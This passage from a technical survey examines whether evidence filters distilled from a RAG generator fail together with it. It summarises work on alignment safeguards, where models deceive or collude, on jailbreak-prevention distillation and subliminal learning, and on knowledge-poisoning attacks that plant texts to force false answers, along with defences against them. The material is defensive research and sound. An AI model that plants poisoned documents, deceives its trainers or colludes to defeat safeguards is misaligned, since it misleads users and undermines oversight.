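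In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. Their main concern was aircraft, where regulators may require less than one failure in a billion hours. Retrieval systems are easier to test. Their components fail on several percent of difficult documents, so a test of ordinary size can measure the joint failures directly.

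### When AI systems write the versions

Language models have made it easier to write many versions of a program, and two studies from 2026 tested whether these versions fail independently. In one, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with the original specification. They had 23 models in five coding tools each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

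Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which two or more versions in the same language failed, and got 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there were only 429 such inputs in total, at least 416 of them caused joint failures in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity behind the shared faults in their own experiment, so the two teams disagree about how much the specification contributes to such failures. For an evidence filter, the equivalent of a specification is the definition of good evidence. If that definition covers only relevance, the filter and the generator can both follow it correctly and still accept a false page.

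Voting still reduced failures about threefold. The average version failed on 387 inputs, the average group of three failed on 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. The reduction was much larger with student programmers, at 17-fold.

The other study is more relevant to distilled filters because it compares versions from the same model with versions from different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They measured how much voting improved reliability, as a fraction of the improvement expected if failures were independent. This fraction was 0.43 for groups of three versions and 0.44 for groups of five, but below 0.3 when all the versions came from one model.

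The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt, which is a reason for caution about safeguards in which the generator checks its own documents under a different prompt. But writing code is a different task from judging evidence. A distilled filter is also a new, usually smaller model, so it may fall somewhere between the same model with a new prompt and an unrelated model.

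A vote among three programs also differs from a filter because it fails when any two programs fail, whereas a misleading document has to get past both the filter and the generator. The studies are better evidence that failures overlap than they are a guide to how many wrong answers a filter would prevent.

### From root cause to coupling factor

β gives the size of the problem but doesn't help anyone fix it. For that, reliability engineers ask what went wrong (the root cause) and what allowed it to reach several components (the coupling factor). In one event that Marshall and colleagues describe, staff drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency diesel generators at the same time for a chemistry check. The root cause was human error, and the coupling factor was that they worked on every tank at once. Had they drained one tank at a time, the same error would have disabled only one generator.

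The same method works for a filter and its generator.

| What the two layers share | How one fault can reach both | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model filters and answers, so a false belief affects both steps | Use a separately trained model as the filter |
| Labels | The generator marks false pages as good evidence, and the filter learns to pass them | Have experts label the training documents, or check them against reference works |
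| Pretraining data | Both models learned the same medical myth from the web | Train the filter on a curated collection, or check claims against one |
| Prompt | Both prompts treat a relevant page as a reliable one | Have different people write the prompts, and ask the filter about reliability separately |
| Input text | Both read the same persuasive page or hidden instruction | Let the filter use other information, such as the publisher, the date and any retraction |
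| Update schedule | One bad batch of data enters both models in the same release | Update one model at a time and test the new pair before the next update |
| Evaluator | One test set approves both models and misses the same error in each | Use separate test sets, written by different people |

A developer who distils a small filter from a large generator may avoid the link through shared weights, but the two models still share labels. Replacing those labels may be the most useful single change, though the models would still be linked through pretraining data and input text.

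The input text is the hardest shared dependency to remove. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend guarding AI components with simpler systems, ideally ones that engineers can verify by conventional means. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the guard needs AI to perceive its surroundings. Evidence filters have this problem. A conventional program can check whether a page about zinc comes from an approved medical publisher, but judging the page's claim requires understanding the text. The publisher check is crude but still a useful addition, because it would fail for different reasons than the generator does.

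Some remedies don't require a second model. Ma and Kvarfordt sorted nuclear events by the defence that could have prevented them, and better maintenance was the most common. For events in which every component failed completely, closer monitoring ranked second, ahead of more diverse equipment. Staggered updates and separate test sets are similar procedural changes, and are probably cheaper than training an independent filter.

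### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) asks a similar question about techniques for keeping advanced AI systems safe. It begins with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated. With a β of 0.1, all ten would fail together in 1% of cases, which is 100 million times as often as if the failures were independent.

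They then compare seven techniques. Three are in use or fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI model's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. The other four are debate between AI systems before a human judge, direct changes to a model's internal representations, "Scientist AI" (a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals), and iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve and learn from.

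For each technique, Dung and Mai consider seven conditions that could make it fail:

- Developers are unwilling to accept its cost.
- AI capabilities grow too far or too suddenly.
- Models learn to deceive early in training.
- AI systems collude.
- Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour.
- Judging a task is no easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

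In Dung and Mai's table, learning from AI ratings and supervision by a weaker system are vulnerable to the same six conditions, which are all those listed except cost. Learning from human ratings is vulnerable to five of those six. Debate and changes to internal representations complement each other much better, because the only condition that clearly makes both fail is that good behaviour doesn't carry over. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two.

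Dung and Mai based these judgements on reasoning rather than measurement and call them exploratory. Some entries are also uncertain. In their table, they list iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they describe it as possibly prone to both. Counting both would raise its failure modes from two to four and weaken their claim that it is among the techniques with the fewest.

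Their method applies to a filter and a generator better than their results do. Listing what could defeat each layer is a good way to find shared weaknesses before anyone has test data. A shared weakness makes joint failure possible, but the list doesn't show how often it happens. Most of their conditions also concern how AI develops as a whole, whereas a filter and a generator may fail together on one document and not on the next.

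The condition that carries over best to retrieval filters is that judging is easier than doing. If recognising a false page about zinc takes as much medical knowledge as answering the question, a small filter trained on the generator's verdicts is unlikely to recognise it better than the generator does. A filter has an advantage when its task is easier than answering, such as checking whether a journal has retracted the study.

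## What a filter inherits when it is distilled from the generator

A filter that learns from a generator can copy the generator's errors, make errors that the generator would not make, or lose abilities that it had before training. Copied errors are the most serious for a layered system, because the filter then lets through the documents that the generator is least able to resist. How many errors the filter copies depends partly on what it learns to imitate.

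### Training signals from the generator

Researchers first used these methods on retrievers, the search components that pick passages from a whole collection. They also suit filters, which score passages too. Much of this work calls the generator the "reader".

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, trained a retriever using the reader's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the input affects the next word. They gave the reader a question and 100 passages and averaged the attention each passage received as the reader began its answer. The retriever then learned to score passages in the same proportions. Training the reader requires questions with known answers, but nobody has to label passages.

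Attention was a good guide to useful passages. The reader answered 48.2% of questions correctly with all 100 passages, 46.8% with the 10 that received the most attention, and 42.9% with the 10 that an existing retriever ranked highest. But attention measures a passage's influence on the reader's answer, so a false passage that changes the answer may also receive a lot of attention.

Izacard and Grave also repeated the process. The new retriever fetched new passages, a new reader trained on them, and its attention trained the retriever again. When the process started from keyword search, accuracy on one set of validation questions rose from 41.2% to 47.9% after two rounds, then fell to 46.2% after a third. In this loop, each model trains on material the other helped select, so a shared preference could grow stronger. Izacard and Grave tracked how closely the two models' rankings agreed during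 training, but published only retrieval and answer accuracy.

The method's success depends heavily on the reader. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling the Magic*, tried it with a reader model of about one billion parameters. Before training, the retriever's hit rate, which measures how often its top five passages contain the answer, was 0.391. Training the retriever on attention from a reader already tuned for the task raised this to 0.645. Using an untuned reader cut it to 0.030, though that run also trained both models at once, which may have contributed to the drop. The system with the worse retriever still answered 27.2% of questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for the system with the better one, probably because the reader could answer many questions without the retrieved passages. A developer who measured only answer accuracy could therefore have missed how bad the retriever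 was.

Yang and Seo (2020), in *Is Retriever Merely an Approximator of Reader?*, used a more direct signal. They trained the retriever to match the reader's ranking scores, which rated how likely each passage was to contain the answer.

FILCO, a system from Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, selects individual sentences. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to label sentences for training. Two don't involve the generator: one checks whether a sentence contains the right answer, and the other counts shared words. The third measures how much the sentence helps the generator:

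score = P(right answer, given question and sentence) / P(right answer, given question only)

If a sentence raises the generator's probability of giving the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, it scores 3. If a false sentence lowers the probability to 0.05, it scores 0.25, and the filter learns to drop it. The generator's weakness therefore helps produce the correct label. This only works for training questions with known answers, and the filter must still recognise misleading sentences for new questions without that help.

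The generator-based labels worked best on three of six test sets. For fact-checking, labels based on shared words worked best, although Wang and colleagues warn that a sentence closely matching a false claim may reinforce the claim.

*Rethinking the Reranker* describes a system that trains a selector and a generator in turn. The selector picks a set of passages, the generator answers several times using them, and the selector's reward depends on how often the answers are right. If the target success rate is 50%, a set that leads to right answers half the time earns the full boundary reward of 1, while a set with a 90% success rate earns 0.2. The generator then trains on these difficult sets. For one 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven test sets rose from 26.9% with ordinary RAG to 39.1%.

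The selector would make a poor filter because it looks for evidence that the generator often gets wrong. The system drops it after training, leaving a generator that copes better with noisy passages. If the same training worked on false pages, it would lower the generator's failure rate, p₂, without adding a layer. Distillation can also run from a safeguard to the generator. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) taught generators to reproduce the decisions of a guard model, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

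| What the student learns from | Use of known right answers | Likely training signal for a false page that fools the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (Izacard and Grave) | To train the reader | High score, if the page shaped the answer |
| Ranking scores (Yang and Seo) | To train the reader | High score, if the reader ranked the page highly |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | None | "Good evidence", if the generator also trusts the page when judging it |
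| Change in the probability of the right answer (Wang and colleagues) | To score every sentence | Low score |
| Success rate with a set of passages (*Rethinking the Reranker*) | To score every set | Highest reward if the generator still succeeds at the target rate |

A filter trained on the generator's attention, ranking scores or verdicts learns to rate pages as the generator does. A developer who has correct answers to the training questions can instead measure how a page affects the accuracy of the generator's answers, which is a much better basis for a safety filter.

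### How a wrong score reaches the student

Izacard and Grave and Yang and Seo both trained the retriever by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The training program converts each model's scores for a question's passages into shares that add up to 1. If Pᵢ is the teacher's share for passage i and Sᵢ is the student's, the loss is:

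KL loss = sum over passages of Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Sᵢ)

The loss is zero when the student's shares match the teacher's. It contains no term for the truth.

Suppose the search about zinc and pregnancy returns a sound study, a false page and an unrelated page. The teacher wrongly ranks the false page first, while the student initially ranks the study first. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for a passage is Sᵢ − Pᵢ, so a training step of size 1 changes that score by Pᵢ − Sᵢ.

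| Passage | Teacher's share | Student's share before | Change in student's score | Student's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound study | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.37 |
| False page | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.40 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated page | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.18 |

After one step, the student ranks the false page first. The loss has fallen from 0.34 to 0.13, so the training record shows an improvement. If the label had correctly given the study a share of 1, the same step would have raised the study to 0.68 and cut the false page to 0.18.

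Yang and Seo divided the scores by a "temperature" of 3 before converting them into shares, which makes the shares more even. In this example, the teacher's shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would become about 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24. The student would then learn a weaker preference for the false page, but the false page would still come first.

The example adjusts the scores directly, but in practice training adjusts the student's weights, so whether an error spreads to other questions depends on whether the student can learn a pattern from it. If the teacher's mistakes are unrelated, other training examples may cancel them out. If the teacher regularly accepts false advice in confident clinical wording, as in Mount Sinai's account of the cold-milk note, the student can learn to do the same. Distillation is therefore likely to pass on the teacher's systematic errors more faithfully than its occasional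 ones.

This loss also teaches the student which passage is best but not whether any of them is good enough, because adding the same number to every score leaves the shares unchanged. If all three pages were false, their shares would still add up to 1. A developer who wants the filter to reject all three has to set a minimum score using other data.

### What a retriever adds to its reader

Yang and Seo asked whether the retriever was just a faster, less accurate version of the reader. Their retriever encodes the question and each passage separately, while the reader processes them together and can detect relationships the retriever cannot. If the retriever's only benefit were speed, the reader should do better as it receives more passages.

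On 1,000 questions, the reader's accuracy peaked at about 30 passages and fell steadily as the number of passages rose to 2,000. Training the reader on more wrong passages moved the peak only to about 40, and training it on randomly chosen ones moved it to 5. Yang and Seo concluded that the retriever was removing passages that would have confused the reader. They suggested that the retriever's simpler design might make it more robust when searching a very large collection.

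This is encouraging for layered systems, but the retriever in that test had not yet learned from the reader. Yang and Seo then distilled the reader into it. The top passage contained the answer for 54.2% of questions, compared with 52.4% when they trained the retriever without distillation. When the reader received only one passage, answer accuracy rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. With the best number of passages for each system, it rose only from 41.5% to 42.1%.

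Perhaps the second gain was small because a reader given many passages can already rank them itself, so a retriever that ranks like the reader adds less. Yang and Seo suspected instead that the reader needed better training to benefit from the new retriever.

The study measured how often the retriever found the answer and how often the reader gave it, but not whether the two models' errors overlapped more after distillation. Both measures could improve while the errors became more alike. The test also used Wikipedia, where most wrong passages are irrelevant rather than deliberately misleading. The results therefore show that a retriever can make up for a reader's weakness, but not that a distilled retriever still does so when the passages are false.

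### Copied blind spots in a safety classifier

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring copied errors, although its models judge users' prompts, not retrieved documents. The researchers wanted a safety classifier small enough to run on ordinary processors. They had Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, label about 97,000 prompts as safe or as one of seven kinds of harm, and trained several small student models on those labels. They then tested all the models on prompts that Llama Guard had not labelled.

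| Model | Misses among 5,761 harmful prompts | False blocks among 600 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher | 1,520 (26.4%) | 29 (4.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a student that writes its verdict | 1,683 (29.2%) | 23 (3.8%) |
| DistilBERT, a student that scores each category | 1,319 (22.9%) | 62 (10.3%) |

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues list as a limitation that the students inherit the teacher's blind spots. That is a reasonable expectation, but they didn't publish how many prompts the teacher and student both missed. The teacher and the Qwen student missed similar numbers of prompts, but the two sets could be very different. The published totals are consistent with independent misses, which would give about 444 shared misses, and with the student missing everything the teacher missed, which would give 1,520 shared misses and a φ of 0.93.

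In total, DistilBERT missed 201 fewer harmful prompts than the teacher, so it must have caught at least 201 that the teacher missed. It also blocked more than twice as many harmless prompts as the teacher, so it may simply be stricter. The Qwen student must have missed at least 163 harmful prompts that the teacher caught, and it can't have copied those misses from the teacher's verdicts on the same prompts.

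The evidence is clearer that one student copied the form of the teacher's verdicts. Llama Guard almost always assigned a single harm category, and only 13 of the 25,997 harmful labels in the main training set had two. The Qwen student never assigned two in the test. DistilBERT and the other students that score each category separately assigned two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. All these students learned from the same teacher, so the student's design affected whether it copied this pattern.

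Every model did badly on harmful advice, which covers dangerous medical, legal and financial guidance. The teacher caught only about 14% of these prompts across the full test. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, since models of very different sizes and designs all performed poorly on it. But the students were all trained on the same teacher's labels, so they could have inherited its weakness. Training a small model on expert labels for harmful advice would help separate the two explanations.

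The team corrected two blind spots by hand. Llama Guard often failed to flag personal information in artificial financial records, and it marked some prompts from collections of attacks as safe. Without the corrections, one small student caught 47.8% of harmful prompts instead of 48.7%, a difference that could be chance. This is weak evidence against correcting labels, because the corrections affected less than 3% of the training data and the team tested them in a single run on one of its weakest students.

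### Errors that the teacher did not make

A student model can end up much less safe than its teacher and less safe than it was before training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), when they tried to make three open models better at resisting jailbreaks in several languages. They trained the models to reproduce the responses of o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts.

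They then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts. The teacher gave an unsafe response to 3.1% of them.

| Student | Unsafe responses before training | After training on all the teacher's refusals | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise for Llama was not statistically significant across repeated runs, but the other two rises were. Copying cannot explain most of Gemma's failures. Even if Gemma had kept all its original failures and added all of the teacher's, with no overlap, it would have failed on only 8.1% of prompts. At least 13.5 percentage points of its failure rate therefore come from prompts on which neither the original Gemma nor the teacher failed.

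Zhang and colleagues suggest that the style of the teacher's refusals was part of the cause. About a third were "boundary" responses, which discussed a sensitive topic carefully without giving harmful help. A student may learn to discuss the topic without learning where the teacher stops. Removing these responses made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and roughly halved Gemma's failure rate. A developer who distils a filter might have a similar problem with documents that the teacher passed for subtle reasons.

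The students also became worse at mathematics. Llama's score on a standard set of school problems fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, Gemma's from 60.6% to 53.0% and Qwen's from 92.1% to 87.5%. Removing the boundary responses hardly changed this, so the decline seems to be separate from the unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a narrow task damages abilities the model already had.

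These students wrote answers, whereas a filter only has to give a verdict or a score. The main comparison also measured the students against themselves before training, so it can't show whether refusals from another source would have caused the same damage. Still, the results are a good reason to test a distilled filter against both its teacher and the model it started from.

### When teacher and student share a base model

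In the examples so far, a careful reviewer could find the problem in the training data, but another kind of inheritance is much harder to see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove everything except the numbers and train a student on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

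*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) explains the original theory of subliminal learning. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's can also move its weights towards the teacher's in other respects. The effect should therefore be weak or absent when they start from different weights.

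Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia models, varying what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as clear transfer if the student's preference for the chosen animal was stronger than every control student's.

| What differs between teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
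| Order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Initial weights and order of the data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Model size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Model family | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance in every case, so it does not require a shared base model, though sharing one makes the effect far stronger.

Other experiments support this pattern, though their results differ on whether anything passes between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction. Qwen students chose "cat" 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, and 1.2% afterward. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between base models.

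Abilities can pass to a student in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student from the same base model trained on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student trained on the base model's answers did not improve. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as its untrained base model's 9.8%. Hidden inheritance could therefore improve a filter as well as harm it.

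Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. In one case, removing those instructions reduced how often the student named wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%.

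Feng and colleagues argue that the effect comes from limiting how freely the student can change, not from LoRA specifically, since other methods impose the same limit. In one test, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the teacher's favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Penalties that kept larger add-ons small also strengthened transfer, as did more training data. Tang and colleagues found transfer even when all the weights were trained. The evidence now favours Feng's view, although everyone agrees that the training set-up matters a great deal.

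A distilled filter could easily meet the conditions for strong transfer. FILCO's filter and generator, for instance, start from the same base model, and its Llama 2 version uses LoRA. The fragility that Nief and colleagues found may offer little protection, because a filter usually runs with the same instructions in training and in use. However, these experiments transferred animal preferences and letter counting, which are very different from a shared tendency to trust false medical pages. A filter that learns only yes-or-no verdicts also receives much less information than a student trained on whole texts.

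Starting the filter from a different model family is a sensible and often easy precaution, but it won't help with wrong labels, because a student from any family can learn them.

A related bias can distort the evaluation of a filter. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that when a language model judges other models' answers, it favours student models trained on its own outputs. The bias was stronger for smaller students and harder to detect on subjective questions. A generator could show a similar bias when grading a filter distilled from it. Even without this bias, the developer would learn little from its grades about errors that the two models share. Human reviewers or documents with known errors would provide a better test.

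### What each kind of error does to joint failures

The table applies these errors to the running example, using invented numbers. Joint failures come only from the 100 documents that fool the generator.

| Filter | Passes among the 100 documents that fool the generator | Passes among the other 900 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies most of the generator's errors | 80 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Copies them and adds errors of its own | 80 | 100 | 0.54 |
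| Does both and has lost a useful ability | 95 | 100 | 0.64 |
| Learned from corrected labels but adds errors of its own | 30 | 100 | 0.17 |

In the second row, the filter misses 100 more documents and φ is much lower, but users still get 80 wrong answers because the generator resists all 100 of those documents. A lower φ after a change in training therefore does not by itself show that the filter protects users better. The extra misses could also become dangerous if the developer later switches to a generator that those documents can fool.

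The effect of a lost ability depends on which documents require it. Suppose a page recommends a daily dose of zinc that doesn't match its weekly total. The generator might detect the mismatch when judging the page but miss it when writing an answer, so a filter that reproduced the generator's judgment would prevent an error. If training has weakened the filter's arithmetic, as it did for the student models in Zhang and colleagues' study, the filter may pass the page even though the generator labelled such pages correctly.

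A developer can tell these cases apart by running each misleading document through the filter, the filter's starting model and the generator, with the generator run once to judge the document and once to write an answer. If the generator rejects a document as a judge but the filter passes it, the filter has not copied that verdict. If the starting model also rejected the document, distillation probably caused the miss.

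When the filter and the generator as judge both pass a false page, the cause is less clear, because the page might deceive almost any model. To investigate, the developer can correct the labels and train the same small model again. If this removes more misses than ordinary variation between training runs would, the excess probably came from the generator's labels. The misses that remain are more likely due to the difficulty of the page or something both models learned in pretraining.

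## Tests of evidence filters on false and true documents

Errors that a filter copies in training harm users only if they get through the complete system. Several teams have planted false documents in RAG systems and counted how often a filter stops the generator from repeating the false claims. None of them compared a distilled filter with an independent one. Most of their filters have a model answer from a page and then measure how the page affects the answer, whereas a distilled filter predicts whether the generator would call the page good evidence.

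### Measuring what a page does to an answer

Attackers plant poisoned documents to make the generator give a particular false answer. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which disease HIV causes and an attacker who wants the system to answer "syphilis".

The planted text has to resemble the question, or the search won't return it, and it has to push the generator towards the false answer. Attackers therefore tend to fill it with words from both. Edemacu and colleagues built a filter, FilterRAG, that looks for this. A small language model acts as a stand-in for the generator. It reads the question and one document and writes an answer. The filter then calculates:

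density = (occurrences in the document of words that match the question or the stand-in's answer) / (number of different words in the document)

Words match if their meanings are close enough, so synonyms count. The filter removes any document with a density of 0.2 or more. Suppose a short planted text has 40 different words, and matching words such as "HIV", "disease" and "syphilis" occur in it 14 times. Its density is 14/40, or 0.35, so the filter removes it. An encyclopaedia passage with 90 different words and 12 matches has a density of 0.13, so the filter keeps it.

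The filter needs the stand-in because the developer can't know in advance which false answer an attacker will choose. If the planted text misleads the stand-in, the stand-in's answer will contain "syphilis", and each repetition of that word in the document will raise the document's density.

Edemacu and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three public collections. For each question, the system retrieved two poisoned and two clean texts, and the generator received at most two of the four. They also tested a second version, ML-FilterRAG, in which a small classifier combines the density with other measures, such as how predictable the text is. Each cell in the table shows GPT-4's results as the share of questions that got the attacker's answer, followed by the share that got the correct one.

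| Question set | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, FilterRAG | Poisoned, ML-FilterRAG | No poisoned texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.0% / 0.0% | 9.0% / 87.0% | 9.1% / 90.5% | 9.0% / 90.8% |
| MS MARCO | 82.4% / 17.3% | 9.0% / 84.0% | 6.0% / 84.9% | 5.0% / 85.1% |
| Natural Questions | 87.0% / 11.9% | 3.0% / 81.8% | 3.0% / 81.0% | 2.0% / 83.3% |

These are large improvements, but the test conditions were favourable. The test used a single attack method, and every question came with as many clean texts as the generator could receive. The results also depend heavily on the filter's threshold. On MS MARCO, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the share of poisoned texts among those reaching the generator from 6.5% to 23%. Lowering it to 0.1 let almost no poisoned texts through, but accuracy fell from 84.0% to 62.4% because the filter also removed clean texts.

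RAGuard, which Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe, uses the generator itself. The generator first answers with all the retrieved documents, then answers again with each document left out in turn. Each document gets a score:

score = (1 − similarity between the two answers) + 0.5 × fall in the generator's uncertainty

The second term counts only if the generator becomes more certain without the document. Suppose that removing the false page in the zinc example gives an answer with a similarity of 0.4 to the original and lowers uncertainty by 0.3. The page then scores 0.75. An unrelated page scores close to zero because removing it hardly changes the answer. The filter discards the document with the highest score. Scoring k documents takes k + 1 generator runs per question, or six runs for five documents.

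RAGuard also has an earlier layer, a retriever trained to rank poisoned documents below sound ones. In a test on Natural Questions with 10% of the documents poisoned, attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time with an ordinary retriever and 7.2% with the trained one. Adding the leave-one-out filter to either retriever reduced the rate to 0%.

The zero comes from a small sample. Only 69 questions had a poisoned document among the retrieved candidates, so the 7.2% rate represents five successful attacks. By the rule of three for tests that find no failures, zero out of 69 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 4%. A second test, with 30% of the documents poisoned, provides stronger evidence. The filter reduced successful attacks from 13 to zero among 190 questions, which puts the upper limit at about 1.6%. Neither test shows that the hardened retriever adds protection once the filter is in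 place, because the filter alone also reached zero.

### Looking for unusual influence or disagreement

Running the generator six times takes a lot of compute. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the generator's attention weights. The method adds up the attention each passage receives while the model writes, then converts the totals into percentages. If one planted passage controls the answer, its share should be unusually high.

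The filter calculates the variance of the passages' percentage shares of attention and removes the passage with the largest share if the variance exceeds 26.2. With ten passages, the average share is 10%. If nine passages have equal shares, the variance reaches the threshold when the tenth receives about 25% of the attention.

Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions:

- The attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved passages.
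- The other passages agree on the correct answer, and at least two of them support it.
- The developer can read the attention weights of the generator or of a substitute model.
- The attacker wants a particular false answer, as opposed to, say, a change of style or a leak of private data.

In the main tests, the attacker poisoned one passage in ten, and the filter could remove at most one passage. On questions about current events, a planted instruction made Llama 2 give the attacker's answer 88.2% of the time. The filter cut this to 5.0% and raised correct answers from 5.8% to 60.2%. It worked less well with a DeepSeek model on the same questions. When the attacker planted false claims, the system gave the attacker's answer 20.3% of the time with one setting of the filter, compared with 17.0% with no filter.

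OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4o's attention weights, so when GPT-4o was the generator, the filter used the attention of Mistral-7B, a small open model trained by a different company. The success rate of planted false claims fell from 26.6% to 9.2%. The filter therefore doesn't need an exact copy of the generator, but it does need a model that the same passages influence.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) have the generator answer the question once from each document alone. A separate, smaller model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The generator writes the final answer from that group.

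When Shen and colleagues planted an instruction in the top-ranked of ten documents, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on current-events questions fell from 77% to 49%. With their filter, accuracy under attack was 70%. The filter lowered accuracy by only one percentage point when there was no attack.

If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance that the selected group contains a planted document provably shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The required accuracy is high, though. The checker's rate of false alarms between two sound answers must be below μ/m, where m is the number of sound documents and μ is a constant smaller than one half. That means a rate below about 6% with eight sound documents out of ten, and below about 0.6% with 80 out of 100.

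The checker that Shen and colleagues used classifies about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly and 70% of ones designed to be difficult. Those figures don't translate directly into a false-alarm rate, but they give little reason to expect one as low as 0.6%. The tests are better evidence for the method than the proof is, at least with today's checkers.

### When a shared weakness helps

All four filters work better when the planted page fools the model they use. FilterRAG's density rises when the stand-in repeats the false answer, and ReliabilityRAG can detect a contradiction only if the generator gives the false answer after reading the planted page alone. A filter that gives verdicts, by contrast, fails when its model is fooled.

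In the running example, the generator would answer wrongly on 100 of the 1,000 misleading documents. Suppose that a small model is also misled by 100 of the 1,000. A verdict-based filter passes those 100, because the small model classifies them as true, and blocks the other 900. An effect-based filter blocks the same 100, because they mislead the small model, and passes the other 900.

| Documents that fool both models | Joint failures with the verdict-based filter | Joint failures with the effect-based filter |
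|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 |

As the two models become more similar, the verdict-based filter works less well and the effect-based filter works better. But the effect-based filter lets 900 misleading documents through, so the system depends on the generator not being misled by most of them. If the developer later switches to a generator with different weaknesses, the filter needs a new model to stand in for the generator.

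A filter can use attention either to favour passages or to remove them. Izacard and Grave trained their retriever to favour passages that received a lot of the reader model's attention, whereas Choudhary and colleagues treat an unusually large share of attention as a reason to remove a passage.

An experiment by Kumar and colleagues gives some idea of how much it helps to measure a document's effect on the answer. They trained one classifier to spot poisoned documents from the text alone and another from measures of what happened when each document was removed from the generator's input. Given one poisoned and one sound document, the text classifier would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 69% of the time, and the effect classifier about 81%. The comparison overstates the effect classifier's advantage, because some of its measures used the correct answer, which a live system doesn't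 have.

A different form of distillation could therefore be useful, in which a developer trains a small model to reproduce the generator's answers to single documents, including its wrong ones, and uses that model as the stand-in. None of these teams tried this. FilterRAG used general-purpose Llama models. With Llama 2 as the stand-in, 21.5% of the texts that reached the generator on MS MARCO were poisoned, compared with 6.5% with Llama 3. Edemacu and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's clearer and more precise answers, so a good stand-in probably has to read documents competently as well as accept their false claims.

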